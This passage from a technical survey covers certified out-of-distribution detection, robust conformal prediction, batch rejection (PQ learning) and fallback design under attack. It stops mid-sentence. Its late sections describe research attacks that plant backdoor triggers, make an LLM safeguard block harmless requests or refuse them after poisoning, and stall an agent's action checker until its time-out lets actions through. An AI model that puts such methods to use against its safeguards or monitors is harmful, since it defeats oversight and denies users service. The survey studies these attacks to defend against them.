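*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) puts a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's detector. The resulting system, DISTRO, adds noise to each image and removes it in a single step, which also removes part of the attacker's change. Averaged over several outside sources, DISTRO's AUROC on attacked images was 83.2% at a budget of 0.01, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. Their guaranteed AUROCs were nearly the same, at 59.5% and 59.6%, because both guarantees come from ProoD's detector.

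Franco and colleagues also used smoothing to calculate a second guaranteed AUROC, which was much higher, at 89.0%. But this figure doesn't show that the flags can't be switched off. Their theorem covers only images whose top class has a smoothed probability p above one half. Within the distance R, it limits the confidence to p + √(2/π) × Φ⁻¹(p). This limit is 0.80 at p = 0.6, but at p = 0.7 it is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the confidence.

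Ideally, outside images have a p below one half, where the theorem doesn't apply. Franco and colleagues gave every such image the lowest possible score, 0, so an outside image with no certificate counted as perfectly detected. They also accepted any positive R instead of requiring a fixed budget. The calculation used 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses far fewer copies but proves nothing about the worst case. Its method, ROSS, calculates an existing score on 25 noisy copies and takes the median. If the median is above the level that 95% of ordinary images exceed, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely. The bonus can change decisions only at a higher threshold, because the final score is above the 95% level exactly when the median is.

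On CIFAR-10, an attack at 8/255 cut the AUROC of the top class probability to 3.8%. ROSS raised the AUROC to 52.7%, and its best version, which uses an approximate distance to the decision boundaries, reached 58.8%. But with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, that version still accepted 82% of out-of-distribution images attacked at 8/255 and 51% of those attacked at 2/255.

Those attacks targeted the underlying score. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, using five noisy copies at 4/255, and found that attack weaker. The 25 copies can run in parallel, so the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

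The noise makes unaltered images harder to tell apart. With an entropy-like base score, raising σ from 0.025 to 0.1 lowered the AUROC on unaltered images from 91.2% to 84.7%, but raised it under attack at 8/255 from 18.9% to 54.3%. A smoothed median can in principle have a certificate. But if σ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every colour value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by more than 17 standard deviations of the noise. A certificate for that distance would be worthless.

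### Sets of labels that survive an attack

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability. Suppose that probability is 90% and there are 999 labelled calibration images. The developer records the probability the network assigns to each image's true label, sorts these from highest to lowest, and takes the 900th as the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label whose probability is at least the threshold. This guarantee holds for any network, though a worse one produces larger sets. A system can answer when the set has one label and otherwise reject the input or show the whole set to a person.

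The promise requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images, and an attack breaks that condition. Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that coverage then falls below the promised level, as *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts. (In this literature, coverage means how often the set contains the true label, not how many inputs the system answers.)

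Gendler and colleagues smoothed each label's score with noise of standard deviation σ and transformed it with Φ⁻¹, so that an attack of size ε can't move it by more than ε/σ. Allowing for a shift of that size in every label's score lets more labels into the set and restores the coverage guarantee. However, they didn't correct for the error in estimating the smoothed scores from a limited number of noisy copies. Later methods did, but the first of them needed about 10,000 copies per image to keep the sets acceptably small.

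Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one. Their method adds noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then calibrates for a higher coverage than it promises:

coverage to calibrate for = Φ(Φ⁻¹(promised coverage) + r/σ).

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for a promise of 90% with σ = 0.5. The second column expresses each distance r as an equal change to every colour value.

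| Attack distance r | Equal change to every value | Coverage to calibrate for | Average labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.3/255 | 91.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 0.6/255 | 93.6% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 99.7% | 10.0 |

In the last row, the set always contains all ten classes. About 205 calibration images can support a coverage of at most 99.5%, so reaching 99.7% requires including every label.

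On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the average set had 14 labels at a distance of 0.06 and 18 at 0.12, and only 14% and 12% of the sets, respectively, had a single label. With a larger network, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took 2 minutes 46 seconds, compared with almost six hours for an earlier method with similar set sizes.

This faster method has a weaker guarantee, because coverage holds only on average over the random noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed. A developer who uses the same random seed every time would therefore lose it.

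Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, avoid noise by building a network whose outputs can't change by more than the input does. The attack distance therefore limits how much each label's score can change. On ImageNet, at a distance of 0.02, their prediction sets averaged 111 labels and took 0.012 seconds per image. The smoothing method they compared it with took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels. But if colour values run from 0 to 1, changing a single colour value by about five grey levels uses up the whole distance of 0.02.

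Massena and colleagues also offer an audit for developers who prefer to keep the smaller, ordinary sets. Using separate labelled data, it counts how often the true label would stay in the set after the worst possible change to the input, then adjusts for sampling error. This gives a minimum coverage for every attack size at once. They use separate data because they found a mistake, similar to overfitting, in an earlier result of this kind by Gendler and colleagues.

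*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* (2026), which addresses attacks on computer networks, instead chooses what the score is computed from so that the modelled attack leaves the score unchanged. This makes the guarantee exact. The approach could suit network traffic, where some features may be beyond the attacker's control, but a photograph has no such features if the attacker can alter every pixel.

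None of these guarantees limits the size of the prediction set. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the sets as large as possible. If the system rejects every input whose set has more than one label, this attack forces rejections without violating the guarantees.

### What the proofs leave open

A certificate for 0.01 does not cover a change of 0.02 or a sticker that replaces part of the image. Meinke and colleagues report that ProoD's guarantees extend to 8/255, but every method here needs some limit on the distance. Guarantees without such a limit require a different approach, which is to judge inputs in batches.

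Each proof applies to one image, so the guaranteed AUROC for one source of out-of-distribution images may not carry over to another. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a digit classifier to have low confidence on photographs, with a budget of 0.3. Its guaranteed AUROC was 99.4% for greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs but 3.3% for handwritten letters, even though its AUROC for unaltered letters was 99.0%. A high AUROC on unaltered images therefore doesn't imply a high guaranteed AUROC.

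GOOD and ProoD aren't designed to protect ordinary images from attack, so an attacker who wants a wrong label accepted can start from one. In tests by Franco and colleagues, ProoD correctly labelled 95.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but only 2.7% under attacks of size 2/255 and none at 8/255. DISTRO correctly labelled 27.1% at 8/255, though the true figure may be lower because its random noise makes standard attacks less effective. Meinke and colleagues suggest combining ProoD's detector with a robustly trained classifier, but the combination would still need its own tests on altered ordinary images.

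The conformal guarantee holds for altered ordinary images, but only on average over all of them. Suppose 140 of 1,000 sets contain a single label and the system answers only those. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses, and in principle all 100 could be among the 140 answers. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests, small sets contained the true label more often than the guarantee requires, but the theorem doesn't ensure this. It also doesn't apply to outside images, which have no true label for the set to contain.

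The draft requirement lets a system accept at most 5% of outside images after changes of up to 8/255. Franco and colleagues calculated certified upper limits on this acceptance rate at a smaller budget of 0.01, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over their sources of outside images, the limit was 72% for GOOD and 100% for ProoD, so ProoD's proof ruled out no acceptances. The detector itself was also weak, since their attacks got 86% of the outside images past it. A supplier using either method could not certify compliance with this part of the draft.

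## Rejecting in batches when test inputs can be anything

Every certificate so far depends on a perturbation budget, but real attackers don't have to respect one. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, cite spammers who get explicit images past content filters by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. Inputs can also change this much without an attacker, as when a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 is given scans of COVID-19 patients. Goldwasser and her co-authors therefore allow any test inputs. They prove that a system can still limit both its wrong answers and its rejections of ordinary inputs if it sees a whole batch of test inputs before deciding which to reject.

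### Why no fixed rule is enough

Suppose a developer fixes the classifier and the rejection rule before deployment. If the system accepts even one input that it mislabels, an attacker who finds that input can submit it every time, and every answer will be wrong. The worst-case error of a fixed rule is therefore either 0 or 100%. A better uncertainty score doesn't change this, because a fixed score is the same for the thousandth copy of an input as for the first.

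To guarantee an error of 0, the rule has to reject every input whose label the training data don't determine, which can mean rejecting almost everything. Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line, and the correct labels are positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. If all 1,000 training examples are negative, the interval could be in any of the gaps between them. To guarantee no mistakes, a fixed rule must reject every number it didn't see in training, including practically all new ordinary inputs.

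### What a batch adds

A batch shows where the test inputs cluster. In the interval example, the system can reject every gap that contains more than, say, ten test inputs and label everything else negative. The true interval contains no training examples, so it must fit inside a single gap. The system makes no errors if it rejects that gap and at most ten if it accepts it, because an accepted gap contains at most ten test inputs. If an attacker sends 500 copies of one number that would be mislabelled, the system rejects the gap containing that number.

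This rule rarely rejects ordinary inputs. The 1,000 training examples divide the line into 1,001 gaps, and on average each gap receives about one in 1,000 new inputs from the same source.

The problem is easier when the training set includes positive examples, because each end of the true interval must then lie between an outermost positive example and the nearest negative one. The system can reject every input in those two gaps and make no errors.

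### What PQ learning guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general version PQ learning. P is the source of ordinary inputs and Q is the source of test inputs, which can be any source at all. The system receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. With high probability, it must then achieve

share of inputs from P that it rejects + share of inputs from Q that it accepts and mislabels ≤ ε.

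In this section, ε is a target for errors and rejections, not a perturbation budget.

The definition sets no limit on rejections of inputs from Q, because no useful limit is possible in general. If the test inputs have nothing in common with the training data, a system that must avoid errors may have to reject them all. The system can only limit these rejections relative to how far the two sources differ:

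share rejected from Q ≤ share rejected from P + statistical distance between P and Q.

The statistical distance between two sources is the smallest share of inputs you would have to replace to turn one source into the other. If the system rejects 2% of ordinary inputs and the distance between the ordinary and test sources is 30%, the system rejects at most 32% of test inputs.

Like robust error with detection, this measure penalises rejecting ordinary inputs but not altered ones, so an attacker who can alter someone else's photograph may still get it rejected. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a version of the guarantee for an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm, sees a batch of ordinary inputs and replaces as many as he likes. The system still rejects few of the inputs he leaves alone.

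### Rejectron, step by step

Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for test inputs whose labels the training data don't settle:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among all the classifiers in the chosen class, find one, c, that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the batch, stop.
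4. Otherwise, reject every input on which h and c disagree, and return to step 2.

In the interval example, h might label everything negative. If 200 test inputs are in one gap, c could be a small interval around them. Both classifiers fit the training data, so the system has no basis for choosing between them and rejects those inputs.

The proof that few errors remain assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to the class and that h labels every training example correctly. The correct rule then agrees with h on all of those examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2, though Rejectron doesn't need to identify it. If the accepted inputs that h mislabels made up more than a share ε of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm couldn't stop.

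Rejectron rejects few ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example. A region that contains no training examples is unlikely to contain many new inputs from the same source if the region isn't too complicated. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, which limits how complicated the rejected region can become.

Step 2 can use an ordinary training routine on an artificial data set. With n training examples, the data set contains n + 1 copies of each, labelled by h, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on a single training example then produces more errors than agreeing with h on the entire test batch.

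### How much data the guarantee needs

The amount of data depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. d is the size of the largest set of inputs to which rules in the class can give every possible combination of labels. For intervals, d is 2, because interval rules can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points, in order, as positive, negative, positive.

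With n training examples and n test inputs, Rejectron keeps both the share of the batch that it accepts and mislabels and the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects below

ε = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For d = 10 and δ = 1%, this gives 17% with n = 10,000 and 2% with n = 1 million. Reaching 5% takes about 145,000 labelled examples and as many test inputs.

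If the test inputs came from the same source as the training data, the error would shrink roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.1% instead of 3.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no algorithm can do better than a constant times √(d/n). When an attacker chooses the batch, n in this lower bound is the smaller of the number of training examples and the number of test inputs, so extra training data can't make up for a small batch.

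### Repeated errors on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 56,000 images for training. Half of the 48,000 test images were new examples of the same letters. For the other half, an attacker took, for each letter, the first image that the classifier mislabelled and submitted 3,000 near-copies of it, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 grey levels.

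Instead of running Rejectron, they trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and rejected any image that this model scored as too likely to come from the test set. With a suitable threshold, the system rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted. It also worked when capital letters replaced the near-copies. This shortcut doesn't have Rejectron's guarantee, and thousands of near-copies of eight images are an easy pattern to detect. An attacker who collected hundreds of different errors would be a harder test.

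The comparison method, SelectiveNet, doesn't look at the test batch. Its error rate was 0.81% on the test set with capitals and 76.78% on the one with near-copies. The second figure presumably covers only the near-copies, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on the ordinary letters in the other half of the set.

### What the guarantee assumes

The correct labelling rule must be the same in training and in use. This is plausible for a filter that detects illegal images, if the law depends only on what the image shows. If the law changes, the guarantee no longer applies.

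The correct rule must also belong to a known class with a limited VC dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η on both ordinary and test inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate on test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs will both be below √(η/8). If η is 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

Finally, the test inputs must arrive together. A website could check a day's uploads overnight and send the rejected images to a moderator, but a car can't wait to collect thousands of road signs before classifying one. Goldwasser and her co-authors also warn against using the method instead of collecting representative training data, partly because rejections may affect some groups more than others.

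### Giving each rejection a fixed cost

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's model, in which every rejection adds a fixed loss c. Their algorithm considers every rule in the class that fits the training labels. It then sets a probability of rejection for each test input so that the highest average loss under any of those rules is as low as possible. The correct rule is one of them, so the actual average loss can't exceed this worst case.

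With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost for a batch of n inputs is at most

c × share of inputs altered + (2d × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

This is the cost the system could guarantee if it knew which inputs the attacker had altered and rejected exactly those. With c = 0.2, d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, an attacker who alters 10% of the batch can raise the average cost to at most 4.9%. Of this, 2.0 points come from the altered inputs and 2.9 from the limits of the training data. For the same d, n and δ, Rejectron's bounds on errors and on rejections of ordinary inputs are 17% each.

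The second term shrinks roughly as d/n. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of √(d/n), because that bound is for PQ learning, which has to limit rejections of inputs from P even if few test inputs resemble them. Kalai and Kanade count only the rejections in the test batch. Their measure suits an operator who pays about the same to handle each rejected input, while PQ learning suits one who has promised ordinary users that the system will rarely turn them away.

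### Finding the rejection region quickly

Both algorithms need a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. This problem is NP-hard for many simple classes of rules, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), by the same two researchers, relates PQ learning to reliable learning, another problem that researchers believe is hard. The difficulty arises even for halfspaces, rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary.

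*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by assuming that ordinary inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test batch than it would be on ordinary inputs. Almost all the test inputs where the squared polynomial exceeds a suitable threshold are outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and searches again until no such polynomial remains. For halfspaces and a fixed target error, the running time is polynomial in the number of input dimensions.

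"Tolerant" refers to a related method that accepts or rejects the whole batch. Earlier versions could reject a batch because of a tiny shift in the data, while the 2024 version accepts batches with a moderate shift.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made PQ learning much faster for several other classes. For boundaries described by quadratic polynomials, when ordinary inputs are random strings of +1 and −1, the running time now grows polynomially with the number of dimensions instead of exponentially.

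A fast algorithm seems to need some assumption about the ordinary data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without such an assumption, a fast method for accepting or rejecting whole batches would also give a fast method for rejecting individual inputs, so rejecting whole batches is just as hard for halfspaces. But they also found that a system can learn halfspaces quickly, whatever the source of the ordinary data, if before seeing the test batch it can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses.

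### When inputs arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. In each of T rounds, an attacker either injects an input of his choice or lets the system receive an ordinary one. He can inject as many as he likes. The system answers or rejects the input, then learns its correct label but not whether the attacker injected it. The total error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of ordinary inputs rejected, so rejecting an injected input adds nothing to it. The attacker can no longer add errors by repeating an input the system got wrong, because the system learns the correct label the first time.

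If the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total error grows at most as d² × log T. When it is uncertain, the algorithm abstains unless a mistake would rule out many of the remaining possibilities. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the original proofs and presents a revised algorithm.

In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a system that doesn't know the distribution can do much worse than one that does. For one class with a VC dimension of only 1, every algorithm's total error is at least a constant times √T.

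Their proof uses a tree in which every node has many children. The correct rule labels the nodes along one path from the root positive and all other nodes negative. With T = 10,000, the attacker divides the rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 100 children of one node on the path, and exactly one of those children is positive. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the attacker injects the other 99, but the system cannot tell the blocks apart.

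If the system rejects an input, there is a 1% chance that the input was ordinary and the rejection counts as an error. If it answers, its best guess is "negative", which is wrong 1% of the time until the positive child has appeared. In about 37% of blocks the positive child never appears, so answering causes at least 0.37 errors per 100 inputs on average. Either way, the expected total over 10,000 rounds is at least about 37 errors. Information from one block doesn't help in the next. A system given the ordinary distribution could reject everything in the other 99 blocks without error and make at most one mistake in the ordinary block.

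Two other 2026 papers give upper limits for systems that don't know the distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) covers every class with a finite VC dimension, as long as the attacker plans all injections in advance. In November, *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) improved the limit for halfspaces, with a result that holds even against an attacker who reacts to the system's answers. The table compares the results at T = 10,000, ignoring constants, further logarithms and the complexity of the class.

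| Ordinary distribution | Class of rules | Total error grows as | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | VC dimension 1 | log T | 9 |
| Unknown | VC dimension 1, hardest case | √T | 100 |
| Unknown | Halfspaces in two dimensions (Edelman and Goel) | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Unknown | Halfspaces in any dimension (Montasser) | √T | 100 |
| Unknown | Any finite VC dimension, injections planned in advance (Yu and Blanchard) | T^(3/4) | 1,000 |

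For the simplest classes, not knowing the distribution raises the total from about 9 to about 100, or from 0.09% to 1% of the inputs. At T = 1 million, it raises the total from about 14 to about 1,000. But to achieve the lower totals, the algorithm has to be able to calculate exact probabilities under the ordinary distribution, and most developers have only a sample of ordinary inputs.

A system can't avoid the higher total by focusing on one kind of error. Yu and Blanchard proved that for some class of VC dimension 1, and any a between 0 and 1, every algorithm can be forced to make either about T^a wrong answers or about T^(1−a) rejections of ordinary inputs. At T = 10,000, an algorithm that keeps its wrong answers below about 10 can be forced to make about 1,000 wrongful rejections, again ignoring constants.

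### How far the theorems reach towards deep networks

Rejectron's guarantee covers any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which includes neural networks of a fixed size. But a network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. With a VC dimension of 1 million, reducing Rejectron's bound to 5% would take about 29 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. The proof also requires finding the network with the fewest errors, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

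A flexible network causes another problem in step 2, because it may be able to memorise the training labels and still disagree with h almost anywhere else. Rejectron would then reject nearly everything. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, consider this lack of control over overfitting the main obstacle to using Rejectron in practice. The size of the artificial data set is also an obstacle, since it would have more than 3 billion entries for the 56,000 training letters.

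Their adaptation, the Detectron, trains new networks to agree with the original on the training data and disagree with it on the test inputs. It gives each test input a small weight instead of copying the training examples, and it checks that the new networks still perform well on unseen ordinary inputs. It then compares how much the new networks can disagree with the original on the test batch and on a fresh ordinary batch. It can detect some shifts from as few as ten test inputs. However, it warns only that the batch as a whole has changed in a harmful way, and doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the inputs that a network accepts.

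Among the methods that handle inputs one at a time, Montasser's November result comes closest to deep networks. His algorithm places each candidate rule between two others, one that is positive only where the candidate is and one that is positive everywhere the candidate is. Each pair gives a label where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. In each round, the algorithm follows a randomly chosen pair, favouring those that have made fewer mistakes. The correct labels don't have to follow any rule in the class, because the guarantee compares the system's errors with those of the best rule.

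This guarantee extends to feed-forward networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It does not cover modern image classifiers, whose units have continuous outputs, and the bound would be too loose for them even if it did. Even for a single halfspace in D dimensions, the bound on wrongful rejections includes a term of D² × log D × (log T)², where T is the number of inputs the system receives. For CIFAR-10 images, with D = 3,072 and T = 10,000, this term exceeds 6 billion, ignoring constants, which is far more than the number of inputs.

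## Handling rejected inputs without creating a new weakness

Any system that rejects inputs needs a fallback to handle them. A fallback that handles them badly can undo the benefit of rejecting them, and one with limited capacity gives attackers a new target to overload.

### The requirement passes to the fallback

A self-driving car's classifier might reject an altered photograph of a road sign and pass it to a stronger model as a fallback. If the fallback misreads the sign, the car acts on a wrong label even though the classifier met its own requirement. The whole system therefore fails on an input if any change within the perturbation budget causes the classifier to assign a wrong label without rejecting the input, or to reject an input that the fallback then handles wrongly.

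A classifier might correctly label 1,000 unaltered photographs. An attacker who alters them can make it accept 50 with wrong labels and reject the other 950, so its robust error with detection is 5%. If the fallback then mislabels 100 of the 950 rejected photographs, the system's error is 15%. Testing the fallback on ordinary rejected photographs wouldn't reveal this, because those are blurred or ambiguous and weren't designed to mislead.

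Handing an input over only helps if the fallback is more likely to get it right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the error is lowest if the system defers whenever

p ≤ a,

where p is the probability of the most likely class and a is the expert's chance of being right about that input. This is Chow's rule with the fixed cost c replaced by the expert's error rate, 1 − a. If consulting the expert also costs k, the condition becomes p ≤ a − k. With p = 0.75 and a = 0.9, for example, deferring pays as long as k is at most 0.15.

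An attacker can change p and may also be able to lower a. A developer who estimates a from ordinary inputs may therefore send altered inputs to an expert who gets them wrong.

### A person, a stronger model, a stop or a refusal

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into those that always give an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and those that protect the quality of the answers by using more resources or giving no answer. If the system rejects a share r of its inputs, the average cost per input is

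cost of the classifier + r × cost of the fallback.

By one estimate, a person takes about a thousand times as long as a classifier. If the classifier takes 5 milliseconds and a person takes 5 seconds to review each rejected input, the average time per input is 105 milliseconds at a rejection rate of 2%, and about 2.5 seconds at 50%.

| Fallback | Delay | Cost | What the same attack can do |
|---|---|---|---|
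| Person | Seconds, plus time in a queue | Wages for each rejected input | Small pixel changes usually don't mislead people, but a flood of rejections can exhaust them |
| Stronger model | Milliseconds, plus time in a queue | Extra computation | The altered input may mislead it too, and a flood can overload it |
| Safe stop | Almost none | Lost service, and sometimes danger | Cause the stop |
| Refusal | Almost none | Falls mainly on the user | Deny service |

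A system can also give every rejected input the same answer, such as treating every doubtful email as spam. No attack can change that answer, but it is often wrong.

The stronger model needs the most testing, because it receives the same altered input and may share the classifier's weaknesses. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which a small classifier on a device sends doubtful images to a larger one on a shared server. The small classifier answers if its top probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.72. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the combined system was 89.8% accurate, compared with 74.3% for the small classifier alone and 90.8% for the large one alone. It sent only 46% of the images to the server.

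Changes of up to 8/255 that narrowed the gap between the top two probabilities raised that share from 46.3% to 99.9%. The attack did not target the large classifier, but it still lowered its accuracy on the same 999 images from 90.6% to 82.4%. An attack designed to mislead both classifiers would presumably do more damage.

In one version of the attack, the attacker knew only whether each image had gone to the server. Trying up to 30 random patterns per image raised the share to 88.5%. Response times could reveal where an image went, since the small classifier takes 1.3 milliseconds and the large one 27.4, though Gu and colleagues didn't test that over a real network. A single pattern, prepared in advance and added to every image, raised the share from 45.9% to 78.8%.

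### When rejections exceed capacity

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and rejects 2% of them, which sends 20,000 cases to reviewers who can handle 25,000 a day. An attacker who forces 10,000 more rejections raises the total to 30,000 and leaves 5,000 without a review.

Gu and colleagues give a formula for the share of traffic an attacker must control to use up all the capacity:

(capacity − ordinary rejection rate) / (rejection rate under attack − ordinary rejection rate),

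with capacity expressed as a share of all inputs. If the attacker can get every altered input rejected, this is (0.025 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.5% of the traffic. In Gu and colleagues' system, it was 50%. The difference arises mostly because their system already sent 46% of ordinary inputs to the server, so a forced rejection at most doubled the expected work per input, roughly. In the review example, it multiplies the expected work by 50. A classifier that rarely rejects anything saves money on ordinary days but is easier to turn against its fallback.

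Delays also grow before the queue overflows. Gu and colleagues simulated a server that the attack had pushed to full capacity. The 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users' requests to the server rose about tenfold, and between 2.3-fold and 12.8-fold under other assumptions about when requests arrive.

The operator has to decide in advance what happens to the 5,000 unreviewed inputs. Accepting the classifier's withheld labels is dangerous if wrong labels do serious harm. If the reviewers choose their 25,000 cases at random, each rejected input has a one in six chance of escaping review. An attacker with 100 malicious inputs in the queue would get about 17 of them past review by sending enough other inputs to overload the reviewers. Loosening the threshold until only 25,000 inputs are rejected has the same fault, and the attacker can prepare inputs that fall just short of the normal threshold.

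Refusing all 5,000 keeps wrong labels out, but it would also turn away about 3,300 ordinary inputs. Holding them until the next day is more practical for an app store than for a car. If the attack continues for ten days, the backlog reaches 50,000. After it stops, the reviewers have time for only 5,000 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes another ten days.

Refusing or holding doubtful inputs is the safer default for a filter that looks for malware or illegal images, but a service that sorts holiday photographs can accept doubtful labels. In either case, reviewers should see the most dangerous cases first rather than in order of arrival.

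Limits on each sender can keep one attacker from using up shared capacity. Gu and colleagues' defence limits each source's server requests, reserves half the queue for authenticated users and serves them first. An attacker can get around the per-source limits by using many fake accounts that each send few requests. Under such an attack, 0.1% of authenticated users' requests missed a 100-millisecond deadline, compared with 90.5% of other honest users' requests.

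An optional combined limit on all unauthenticated requests nearly eliminated late answers. However, whenever the system turns a request away, it returns the small classifier's doubtful label, which reduced the estimated accuracy for honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%. That may be acceptable for sorting images, but a malware filter shouldn't let a file through based on a doubtful label.

An attacker can also set up forced rejections during training. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz studied systems that reject any input whose label they can't certify. With control over the training of a digit classifier, they planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, using a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The classifier could certify 97.1% of ordinary digits at a perturbation budget of 0.02, but only 14.6% of digits with the square. The system would therefore reject about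 3% of ordinary digits and 85% of those with the square.

They also managed this without controlling the training, by adding 1% extra images with the square and random labels to the training data. With a network trained for certification, the certified share of triggered digits at the same budget fell from 97.2% to 33.8%, while the share for ordinary digits didn't change. At a budget of 0.05, the poisoned images had almost no effect on that network. Ordinary acceptance tests can't detect such a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, and the existing defences that Lorenz and his co-authors tried did little to stop it.

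In an app store, for example, if an attacker hides the trigger in a code library that many developers use, honest developers will submit it for him, and limits on each sender won't help. The operator can still notice that the rejected apps have something in common.

A clause on the fallback for the draft requirement might read:

Reviewers can handle 25,000 inputs a day. When the queue is full, the system withholds the label and tells the sender that a review is pending. It never accepts a withheld label just because the review is delayed. No account may use more than 50 reviews a day. The operator investigates if rejections exceed 22,000 in a day or if rejected inputs share an unusual feature.

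### Forced false alarms against language-model safeguards

Many language-model services use a second model as a safeguard to block requests it classifies as unsafe. Most research concerns harmful requests that get past the safeguard. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) instead made safeguards block harmless requests.

An attacker who can add text to a user's requests, for example by persuading the user to install a malicious prompt template, can make a safeguard reject those requests. The attacker starts with an openly harmful phrase that triggers the safeguard, then repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of it, keeping versions that still trigger the safeguard but are shorter and look less harmful. The result is a short string of broken words. Strings of about 30 characters caused Llama Guard 3, a widely used safeguard, to block more than 97% of users' requests,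 including programming questions and mathematics problems.

That attack used the safeguard's internal parameters, which are public. Zhang and colleagues also attacked by poisoning the training data. A ChatGPT model fine-tuned on 20 poisoned examples refused 78% of harmless requests.

Expanding what a safeguard checks can increase exposure to denial of service. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recommends that safeguards examine images as well as text, because attackers can move a harmful request into an image. It adds that the wider check refuses more harmless requests, which an attacker may exploit to deny service.

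A safeguard can also fail by taking too long. *From Shield to Target* (2026) presents an attack on safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes. The attacker supplies text that makes the safeguard reason for much longer before it reaches a verdict. The operator therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the rule lets the agent go ahead with the action, an attacker can bypass the check by delaying it.

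### Attacks on the choice of expert

In some systems, a component called a rejector decides whether to send an input to the main classifier or to one of several experts, which may be people or other models. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked rejectors in systems where the classifier and the experts are already trained.

An untargeted attack sends the input to any unsuitable expert, while a targeted attack sends it to one the attacker has chosen. The attacker might pick an expert he knows to be weak, or a business partner who earns a fee for each case.

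Their defence, SARD, trains the rejector to keep its preferences steady. For each possible destination j, the training loss contains

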